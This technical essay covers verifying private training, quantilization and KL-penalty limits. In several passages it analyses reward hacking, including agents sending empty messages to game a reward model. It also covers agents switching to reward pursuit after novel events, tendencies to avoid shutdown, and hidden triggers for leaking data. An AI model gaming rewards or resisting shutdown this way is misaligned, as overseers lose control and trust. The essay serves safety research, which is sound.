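Confidential-DPproof, a system from 2024, applies the same approach to privacy. It proves to an auditor that the owner ran DP-SGD correctly, without revealing the data or the model. An audit cannot offer this assurance because, as *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) points out, a training algorithm could contain a hidden trigger that makes it output its entire training dataset. The paper looks for proofs that take less compute to check than training does, so that the public could check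 them.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the owner of the model still chooses the data. If the hospital entered one patient's history as 50 separate records, the proof would still be valid, but the patient would have far less protection than the stated ε implies. The paper suggests that the owner could prove that every record carries a valid signature from one individual.

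| Method | What a successful check establishes | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | The replayed steps produced the published results exactly | 1.61 billion parameters | About 5 times that of ordinary training |
| Signed log with random replay (Liu and Sharma) | The logged steps very probably followed the declared procedure | 2.02 billion parameters | At most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory |
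| Kaizen, a zero-knowledge proof | The stated algorithm produced the committed model | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| Confidential-DPproof | The owner ran DP-SGD correctly | A CIFAR-10 classifier | Around 100 hours |
| zkUnlearner (Wang and colleagues) | Retraining left out the deleted records | A network with four hidden units | 0.94 seconds for a step with 50 records |

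The figures for Kaizen and Confidential-DPproof come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At 15 minutes a step, a run as long as VaultGemma's 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, even if each step were as small as one for VGG-11. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, but that model is 200 times smaller than the largest one they tested. Proofs take less time if the developer trains only a small add-on to an existing model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for this kind of training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes.

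*zkLLMPoT* itself handles much larger models, taking 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. Its name stands for a proof of training, but it proves the result of a behavioral test. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then picks some test data, and the proof shows the model's score and guarantees that the developer did not swap the model. The proof is quick because it does not depend on how long the training took, and for the same reason it cannot show whose records the model was trained on.

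Another alternative is trusted hardware, in which a secure processor runs a program in isolated memory and signs a statement identifying that program. This adds far less computation to ordinary training than constructing a proof does, and model size is limited mainly by what the hardware can hold. But *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that people have to trust the hardware or a third party. In 2018, for example, an attack called Foreshadow extracted signing keys from Intel's secure processors, which an attacker could use to forge the statements. Wang and colleagues add that an earlier unlearning scheme based on secure hardware did not prevent forging either.

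### From a proved algorithm to the program that ran

All these methods show that a certain program ran. Showing that the program protects people's privacy requires a separate proof about the program itself.

Suppose the hospital publishes how many of its patients have a reading above 140. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The program adds Laplace noise to the count. The noise has a probability density at v proportional to e^(−ε|v|). Any published figure is then at most e^ε times as likely with a given patient's record as without it.

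*Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) shows how to check such a claim with ordinary verification tools. The method turns the program into a new one that simulates two runs in lockstep on neighboring datasets. When both runs reach the step that adds noise, the new program gives them the same output and increases a counter by ε times the difference between their counts. This increase reflects how much more likely that output could be in one run than in the other. If a verifier can prove that the runs always end with the same output and that the counter never exceeds some limit, the original program is differentially private with that limit as its ε. Two noisy counts would add 2ε to the counter. The new program contains no randomness, so the verifier doesn't have to calculate probabilities.

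No such method works efficiently for every program. *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser that checking differential privacy is complete for the complexity class coNP^#P, even with the full code. Roughly, a verifier has to count how many random choices lead to each set of outputs, for every pair of neighboring datasets. That result concerns the hardest programs, and developers can make theirs easier to verify by using standard noise routines whose privacy loss is already known.

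The lockstep proof assumes that the noise routine is correct, but Impagliazzo and colleagues warn that real computers may not satisfy the assumptions of a privacy proof, such as the ability to sample from a continuous distribution. A program usually generates Laplace noise by picking a random number U between 0 and 1, taking −ln U (for ε = 1), and choosing a random sign. If a computer could only produce 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 for U, the noise would be 1.61, 0.92, 0.51 or 0.22, with either sign. For a true count of 10, the program might then publish 10.22 or 9.49. None of the figures it could publish for a count of 10 would be possible for a count of 11. Every published figure would reveal the true count, even though the formula is correct.

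Real computers allow far more values of U, but the possible outputs still have gaps between them, and the last few digits can reveal which dataset was used. Ilya Mironov demonstrated this attack in 2012. An audit that only checks whether a score passes some threshold would ignore those digits. One remedy is to add whole-number noise to whole-number counts, so that every output is possible from either dataset, and to generate that noise with exact arithmetic. SampCert, a library by researchers at Amazon and several universities, includes such noise routines, with correctness proofs checked by the Lean proof assistant.

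Rounding can also let one record change the total by more than the intended limit. On the three-digit computer, 4 and 1,000 add up to 1,000, because the exact sum of 1,004 is rounded down. If another record with the value 4 is added first, the exact sum is 1,008, which is rounded up to 1,010. A developer who clipped every record to at most 4, apart from the fixed 1,000, would add enough noise to hide a change of 4, but the actual change is 10.

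A proof of training can be valid even when the training program is faulty. A zero-knowledge proof could have correctly shown that the published code for backpropagation clipping ran exactly as written, and the models would still have had far too little noise.

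## Quantilization and its bound on expected cost

Differential privacy limits how much one patient's record can raise the probability of any result of training, including harmful ones. Quantilization puts a similar limit on an agent whose designers have given it an incomplete goal. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 because a utility function, the score an agent tries to maximize, rarely includes everything its operators care about. MIRI gives the example of an agent that trades stocks to make money without regard for whether it crashes the market.

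A utility function that ignores some harm can still be a good guide to ordinary actions. For example, among the trades a human broker would consider, the more profitable ones may be no more harmful than the rest. But a maximizer looks for the single highest-scoring action, and if crashing the market pays slightly more than any harmless trade, it crashes the market. A more capable maximizer is more likely to find such an action.

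The same problem arises in best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a program keeps the one that a second model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this method is vulnerable when the scores are accurate only for typical answers. The top score may then go to an unusual answer that the second model has misjudged.

### The definition and the proof

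A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution of actions, ranked by utility. One way to build a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is to draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest utility. As long as no action has a negative cost, the total cost of those 100 can't exceed the total cost of all 1,000, so their average cost is at most ten times the overall average.

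The exact definition uses probabilities instead of a sample. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. A q-quantilizer goes down the ranking and stops at the action where the base probabilities add up to at least q. It picks each action above that one with probability p(a)/q, gives that one the remaining probability, and never picks any action below it. Suppose a broker makes trade A 5% of the time and trade B 10%, and A has the highest utility, followed by B. A 0.1-quantilizer picks A with probability 0.05/0.1, or 50%, and B the other 50% of the time. With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it ends up picking only the highest-utility action that the base distribution ever picks.

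Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the action's cost. The proof of the cost bound takes three lines:

1. By definition, Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a.
2. Since c(a) is not negative, Q(a)c(a) ≤ p(a)c(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all actions, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

The operators need only a good reason to believe that the average cost under the base distribution is low; they don't have to know the cost of any particular action. The proof doesn't use the utility function, so the bound holds even if that function ranks the worst action first.

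A common objection to agents that settle for a good-enough result is that such an agent might build a maximizer to do its job. MIRI notes that a quantilizer could do this too, but is less likely to if that action is very unlikely under the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as an agent that samples from the base distribution. If that agent would build a maximizer once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000.

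### A rare and costly action

Suppose the base distribution picks a certain action once in a million decisions, and the utility function ranks that action first. The action costs a million units and all others cost nothing, so the base distribution's expected cost is 1.

| Agent | Probability of the costly action | Expected cost per decision | Chance of 10,000 decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
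| Base distribution | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0% |

Both quantilizers reach their bounds exactly, because the costly action is at the top of the ranking. If it were below the cutoff, they would never pick it.

A tester would catch this maximizer on the first run, but confirming that an agent meets the bound is much harder. Suppose a supplier claims that an agent is a 0.1-quantilizer, and the agent completes 10,000 test runs without picking the costly action. By the rule of three, the probability of that action is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows an expected cost of 300, thirty times the quantilizer's limit. Lowering that upper bound to 10 would take 300,000 runs without the costly action, but a genuine 0.1-quantilizer would pick it about three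 times in that many runs and has only a 5% chance of never picking it.

The problem gets worse as the costly action gets rarer. Suppose the base distribution picks an action once in a billion decisions and the action costs a billion units. If an agent picks it once in a million decisions, the agent's expected cost is a hundred times the limit for q = 0.1, yet the action would almost never appear in a test of 10,000 runs. If it did appear, the tester would still have to recognize it as costly, but quantilization is meant for costs that nobody has thought to list.

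Inspecting the program is more promising. If the code draws 1,000 actions from the right distribution and picks one at random from the 100 with the highest scores, the bound holds no matter how the program computes the scores.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Suppose a strategy S guarantees that its expected cost is at most t times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be. Let p(a) and S(a) be the probabilities that the base distribution and S give to an action a. If a has cost 1/p(a) and every other action has cost 0, the base distribution's expected cost is 1 and the expected cost of S is S(a)/p(a). The guarantee therefore requires S(a) to be at most t × p(a) for every action a. A strategy maximizes expected utility under these caps by giving the best action as much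 probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This strategy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

Best-of-N selection also bounds expected cost. An action can be selected only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same tenfold bound as a 0.1-quantilizer. But if utility is an action's percentile in the base distribution, best-of-10 averages about the 91st percentile and the quantilizer averages the 95th.

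A strategy that always picks the same action has a much weaker guarantee, because its probability ratio for that action is 1/p(a). Carey points out that this affects algorithms that choose the action with the highest weighted sum of an imitation score and a reward. When the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the base distribution gives each individual action a probability of zero, so there is no limit on how badly such an algorithm could do.

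### When good and bad surprises offset each other

The bound covers only costs. Operators may know only the weaker fact that the base distribution is acceptable overall, with unlisted benefits making up for unlisted harms. Carey models this by treating an action's true value as its stated utility plus a hidden part, which can be positive or negative and is known only to average at least −k under the base distribution. Carey then asks which strategy guarantees the most true value in the worst case.

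If there are no hidden gains, this is Taylor's original problem, and quantilizing has the best guarantee. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the expected hidden loss is at most 10. Quantilizing is still best if hidden gains are possible but limited, though the guarantee gets weaker. If an action can have a hidden gain of up to 5, the worst expected hidden loss rises to 55. This happens when the top tenth of actions each have a hidden loss of 55 and all the others have a hidden gain of 5. The base distribution still has an average hidden loss of 1, but the quantilizer picks only from the top tenth.

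Quantilizing is no longer the best choice when losses are limited but gains are not. Suppose the highest stated utility is 100, the top tenth averages 90, the base distribution averages 50, and k is still 1. If no action has a hidden loss greater than 20, maximizing guarantees 80, quantilizing 70 and imitating 49. If hidden losses can reach 1,000, imitating still guarantees 49, but maximizing guarantees only −900 and quantilizing −910. Carey's proof establishes that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating. (The theorem as printed puts every strategy's guarantee below both, which can't be right when the two differ.)

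If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. Every other strategy picks some action more often than the base distribution does and some other action less often. A huge loss on the first action and a huge gain on the second could cancel out under the base distribution but still give the strategy a large expected loss.

Taylor recognized a version of this problem. According to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose the base distribution is equally likely to choose an action that gains a million units or one that loses a million, and the stated utility function ranks the harmful action higher. The base distribution breaks even on average, but a 0.5-quantilizer loses a million every time. The cost bound still holds, because the harms alone average 500,000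 under the base distribution and the bound is twice that. So a base distribution that has broken even or done well in the past is not necessarily safe to quantilize. The operators need to know that its harms are small without subtracting any benefits. That seems plausible for a narrow task such as choosing among designs for a machine part, but much less so for an agent whose decisions affect many people for years.

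### The objection that a quantilizer is a limited optimizer

Some critics object that a quantilizer is no different from a maximizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, which would be about 10 bits for q = 0.001. Suppose the base distribution consists of random instructions, so that an n-bit strategy has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best n-bit strategy then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, and a quantilizer with q around 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well. Conversely, a maximizer can use its n bits to pick from a numbered list of about 2ⁿ random strategies, one of which will probably be in the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution. The two agents therefore do equally well at the stated goal, give or take a few bits. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the critics conclude that quantilization fails too.

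The equivalence is sound, but what an agent can do with 10 bits of selection depends on the base distribution. The objection succeeds if the base distribution is random motor commands for a humanoid robot, since nearly all of them just make it twitch. Getting a cup of coffee would then require a very small q, which would make the cost bound too loose to be useful.

Now suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time. A quantilizer that imitates them with q = 0.25 picks only successful attempts. A maximizer with two bits could choose among four human attempts, with a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. Both agents are useful, and neither makes any human attempt more than four times as likely as it was in the base distribution. As the objection correctly implies, picking at random does not make an agent safe unless the base distribution is safe, but the cost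 theorem already depends on that.

The equivalence also covers the stated utility but not the costs. If the designers of a 10-bit maximizer assigned one of its codes to an action that the base distribution picks once in a billion decisions, the maximizer could pick that action every time.

### The same ratio in differential privacy

The max-divergence of one distribution from another is the logarithm of the largest ratio, over all outcomes, of the first distribution's probability to the second's. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, notes that an algorithm is ε-differentially private exactly when the max-divergence between its output distributions on any two neighboring datasets is at most ε. A quantilizer's choices have a max-divergence of at most ln(1/q) from the base distribution. If ε = ln(1/q), then q = 0.37 corresponds to ε = 1, q = 0.1 to ε = 2.3, and q = 0.001 to ε = 6.9.

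The three-line proof also works for differential privacy. If a patient assigns a non-negative cost to each model that training could produce, including her record in the training data multiplies her expected cost by at most e^ε.

Quantilization and differential privacy share some difficulties. Gilbert and McMillan proved that no finite number of runs can verify differential privacy with δ = 0, because a large probability ratio can occur on an outcome too rare to show up. Testing a quantilizer has the same problem. Both guarantees also weaken with repeated use, so two separate choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. Developers can often accept a small δ for privacy, but in a quantilizer, an extra probability δ of the worst action adds δ times that action's cost to the expected cost of each decision. If δ is one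 in 100,000 and the cost is a million, that adds 10.

Differential privacy limits the ratio between two distributions' probabilities in both directions, but a quantilizer limits only the ratio of its own probabilities to the base distribution's. A 0.1-quantilizer never picks most of the actions that the base distribution might pick, and for those actions the ratio of base probability to quantilizer probability is infinite. Leaving out an action can't add to a non-negative cost, though it can lose hidden benefits.

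The two guarantees also require different kinds of trust. Differential privacy limits how much difference a patient's record makes, so she does not have to believe that a model trained without it would be harmless. A quantilizer's expected cost may be ten times that of the base distribution, so its operators have to believe that the base distribution is nearly harmless. The quantilizer's bound is an input-output property, whereas differential privacy is a process property.

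Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use a bound much like the quantilizer's to protect copyright. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, the max-divergence of its output from that of a "safe" model trained without that work is at most k bits. The model's chance of producing something substantially similar to the work is then at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's chance. If the safe model has a 2⁻²⁰⁰ chance of reproducing a passage by accident and k is 50, the model's chance is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

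A network whose parameters encoded its whole training set would completely violate differential privacy, but Vyas and colleagues note that it might not infringe copyright if its outputs never resembled the protected works. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) similarly describes near access-freeness as a constraint on the model that training produces, and differential privacy as a constraint on the distribution over models that training could produce. The copyright guarantee still depends partly on training history, because somebody has to establish that the safe model was trained without the protected work.

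Vyas and colleagues also consider the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the model's outputs instead of taking its maximum. To get a similar bound, they have to assume that the logarithm is rarely far from its average. Without that assumption, the expected cost can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. For example, suppose an agent picks the one-in-a-million action from the earlier example 1% of the time and otherwise imitates the base distribution. Its KL divergence is about 0.08 in natural-logarithm units, less than the 0.105 of a quantilizer with q = 0.9. But its expected cost is 10,000, while the quantilizer's is at most 1.11.

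## Where a trusted base distribution comes from

A 0.1-quantilizer can do up to ten times as much harm on average as its base distribution, so the bound gives little protection if the base distribution is dangerous. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where a trusted distribution would come from, how anyone would estimate its average error, and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

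### Human behavior as a base

The obvious source of a trusted base distribution is a record of what people do. Suppose a trading firm's records contain a million trades and no market crash. By the rule of three, a trade's chance of causing a crash is below about three in a million. If a crash would cost $1 billion, the expected cost could still be $3,000 for a trade by the firm's brokers and $30,000 for a trade by a 0.1-quantilizer. To justify a lower figure, the firm would need another argument, such as that its brokers know what causes crashes and avoid it.

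Choosing q is also difficult. Demski and Garrabrant compare q to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Lowering q raises the stated utility, so an operator who has not yet seen a disaster may keep lowering it. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that the method would survive self-improvement, since a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

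Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. The goals were for a car to reach a finish line quickly, for a hopping robot to travel far without falling, and for a pinball player to score without trapping the ball. In each task, the agent's reward differed from the goal.

| Task | Human recordings | Reward the agent received | What a reward maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
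|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, about the same with larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers learned by imitating only the recordings with the highest rewards. Carey reports results for q between 0.5 and 0.01, although the description of the method gives a range of 0.5 to 0.125. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better at the real goal than agents that had learned to maximize the reward. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but an agent that imitated all the recordings did better than the quantilizers on two of the tasks.

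The pinball result is the most disappointing, because pinball was the only task where the cost bound applied. It applied there because trapping the ball could only make the true score lower than the game score. A shortage of data may be one reason for the result. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, which is very little for a neural network to learn from, while the top 1% of the Hopper recordings is 38 recordings. The theorem assumes that the agent samples exactly from the top of the base distribution, but a network trained on a few examples only approximates that.

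### Random choices as a base

A quantilizer can also work without human examples if its designers have another reason to think that bad options are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that sometimes observe the wrong reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizer explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

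Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a share s of the states are corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of all states have rewards of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most s/(1 − δ), so the agent's expected true reward is at least δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ)). If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best choice of δ is about 0.97, and the agent's expected true reward is at least about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward.

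Everitt and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the rest were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. With δ = 0.2, the quantilizer averaged 0.38 with one goal tile, 0.59 with two and 0.74 with four. These figures are close to the 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 that an agent would average by picking at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt one. But the quantilizer picks only once, so with one goal tile, about half of the runs should end up permanently on the corrupt tile.

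The result depends on what the agent samples. In most environments an agent can't collect reward by standing still, so it has to choose among policies instead of states. If 990 of the house robot's 1,000 high-reward policies are different routes to the shower, picking one at random leads to the shower 99% of the time. Everitt and colleagues address this by sampling among policies that get their reward from different states, but they describe their version as unsuitable for practical use.

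A uniform base can also favor outcomes that keep an agent's options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximizer survives under four of them. A quantilizer with q = 2/3 picks at random between the best two outcomes. It always survives under two of the assignments and survives half the time under the other four, so its average survival rate is two thirds, the same as the maximizer's. By symmetry, the average is the same for every q. If survival led to 999 outcomes and death to one, the average survival rate would be 99.9%.

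Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Roughly, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many rearrangements of any utility function favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. This holds for quantilizers with a uniform base and for agents that take the best of several random draws. A switched-off agent can bring about few outcomes, so under most utility functions both kinds of agent have some tendency to avoid being switched off.

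The theorem is a good reason not to use a uniform base over outcomes, but a much weaker objection to quantilization in general. It covers most rearrangements of a utility function, but the designers' own function may be an exception. It also assumes that the agent can bring about whichever outcome it picks. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. People's behavior is also far from uniform. If the people in the base distribution would resist a shutdown in one case out of 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer resists in at most one out of 100, however many outcomes resistance would make possible.

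### Repeated choices

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the probability ratios of separate choices multiply. Suppose brokers sell a large block of shares on 10% of days, independently from day to day, and ten such days in a row crash the market. The brokers would cause a crash in one of every ten billion ten-day periods. If selling has the highest stated utility, a 0.1-quantilizer that makes a new choice each day sells every day and always crashes the market. This makes a crash 10¹⁰ times as likely, even though brokers often make the same daily choice.

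A quantilizer that chooses once among complete ten-day plans would cause a crash in at most one period out of a billion. The firm could instead keep daily choices and use a larger q. To keep the total factor at 10 over ten days, it would need a q of 0.79, so the agent could rule out only the lowest-ranked 21% of actions each day. Over 250 trading days, the agent could rule out only the lowest-ranked 0.9% each day. Choosing among year-long plans makes better use of the same factor, but it requires a base distribution over such plans, and the firm has far fewer records of whole years than of single trades.

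If the cost of each day's action does not depend on the other days, the multiplication does no harm, because the expected cost of ten daily choices is at most ten times what the brokers' ten choices would cost. That assumption may be fair for many small, unrelated trades, but not for an agent whose actions build on one another. Such an agent may also reach situations that no broker has ever been in. The firm's records show what brokers do on an ordinary day, but not what they would do after nine days of heavy selling, so the agent needs a model that can predict this.

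### A learned model as a base

A model trained on the brokers' records can assign a probability to any action in any situation, which a list of past trades cannot do. Language models do the same for human writing. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to a model of a trusted person's behavior without staying close to the behavior itself.

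Suppose a clerk would never send customers' files to a stranger, but the clerk's records can't completely rule it out, so a model trained on them gives sending the files a probability of one in 1,000. The model is excellent by the usual measure, since the KL divergence of the clerk's behavior from the model is only 0.001. But a quantilizer that uses the model as its base with q = 0.001 could send the files every time. The cost bound would still hold, because it is relative to the model, not the clerk. Training heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what a person does, but only lightly for giving a little probability to what the person would never do, and an agent can exploit those small probabilities.

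Cohen and colleagues prove that more data would not solve this, at least for an idealized learner that considers every hypothesis about the person that a computer program could express. Each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight. Any hypothesis about how the clerk behaves has an altered version that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever actions would earn nearly the maximum reward. If the alteration adds 30 bits to the program, the altered version starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. Both versions make the same predictions until the event happens, so no earlier data can change that ratio.

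An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to pursuing reward. Its total KL divergence from the model over the rest of its life is at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats (natural-logarithm units). As data accumulates, the simplest event still to come gets more complex, because the simpler ones have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

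A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem if it chooses only once. If the model assigns the switch a probability of one in a billion, a 0.1-quantilizer that picks a single policy for its whole lifetime has at most a one in 100 million chance of making the switch. An agent with a KL limit of 21 nats could make the switch every time.

The idealized learner is impossible to build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. They had Mixtral write a student's side of a conversation and trained an agent to write the teacher's side. The agent received more reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as more positive. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation at 10 nats in some experiments and 20 in others.

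The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The first few empty messages accounted for most of the KL divergence, because Mixtral then predicted that the pattern would continue. The 20-nat agent also learned to leave out blank lines so that more messages would fit. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

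A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behavior roughly 22,000 times as likely as under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent probably diverged more from real teachers than from the base model. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push a language model into simple, non-human behavior while diverging little from it. It doesn't test whether the behavior that earns the most reward is usually simple, which the theorem also depends on.

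### Limits in language-model training

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty are two common ways to improve a language model's answers while keeping it close to a base model. Best-of-n selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. With a KL penalty, the developer trains the model to maximize its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model, where β sets the penalty's strength.

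A KL penalty sets no such limit on any single answer. Moving 1% of the probability to an answer that the base model would give once in ten billion times adds only about 0.17 nats of KL divergence but makes the answer 100 million times as likely. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats and gives that answer at most once in a billion times, while another policy with a divergence of 1.4 nats could give it 7% of the time.

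A limited range of rewards restricts how much the best policy under the penalty can raise an answer's probability. That policy multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(U/β), where U is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the base distribution. This limit is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ for β = 0.01, which is too large to offer practical protection. Training may also end at a policy other than the best one.

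If rewards have no upper limit, the penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. It shows that the penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t². The base model then gives an answer with an error above a million once in a trillion times. An agent that gives such answers once in 100,000 times raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence from the base model of less than 0.0002 nats, but its answers are no better on average. By using answers with even larger and rarer errors, the agent can make the gain in reward arbitrarily large and the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

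The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value. The true value of the best policy's answers then rises without limit as the developer weakens the penalty, if answers can be arbitrarily good.

Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among answers above some reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. When the error is unrelated to true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base model, because almost every extremely high score comes from a large error. Under these assumptions, a quantilizer with a very small q does no better or worse than its base distribution.

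Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice, scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 written by a chatbot. Most of the scores followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed, and one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best example 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavier tails and that errors are probably not independent of true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked so far.

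Some alternatives to KL are worse, such as total variation distance, which measures how much probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. A limit of 1% would let an agent move 1% of its probability to any action, including one the base model would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, which is the opposite of what a cautious designer wants.

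The chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL because it averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Moving 1% of probability to the one-in-ten-billion answer gives a chi-squared divergence of about a million. Limiting this divergence also bounds the expected cost, if the developer knows the average squared cost under the base model. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues recommended a penalty based on this divergence to counter reward hacking. By contrast, the 2025 training method DAPO has no KL penalty, because its designers expect a model that learns to reason at length to move far from its starting point.

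### Combining several models

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious way to learn from a trusted person. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. If three hypotheses assign an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and 0%, the imitator assigns it 0%. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

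If one of the plausible hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A limit on an agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the person. Likewise, a quantilizer that never gives an action more than ten times the imitator's probability never gives it more than ten times the person's.

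The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask. Earlier work by Cohen and others proved that the probability of asking approaches zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, though the total number of requests can still be unlimited. Nobody yet has a practical version of the imitator. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

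Consensus sampling, which Adam Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir proposed in 2025, uses several models directly. A program picks one of the models at random, has it write an answer, and looks up the probability that each model gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all, where s is chosen in advance. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it gives no answer.

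On each attempt, the chance of producing any particular answer is the average of its s lowest probabilities across the models. This is at most its average probability under the s safest models, whichever those are. The overall chance of an unsafe answer is therefore at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. Suppose one of three models outputs malicious code half the time and the other two do so one time in a million. With s = 2 and R = 10, the program outputs malicious code at most one time in 100,000. Its operators don't need to know which model is faulty or be able to recognize malicious code.

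Consensus sampling replaces trust in one model with trust in some unknown group of s models. It doesn't help if the models all share a fault, which is a real possibility when developers train on much the same text. The safe models also have to agree, but two good models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, and the method will then often give no answer. The risk also adds up with repeated use.

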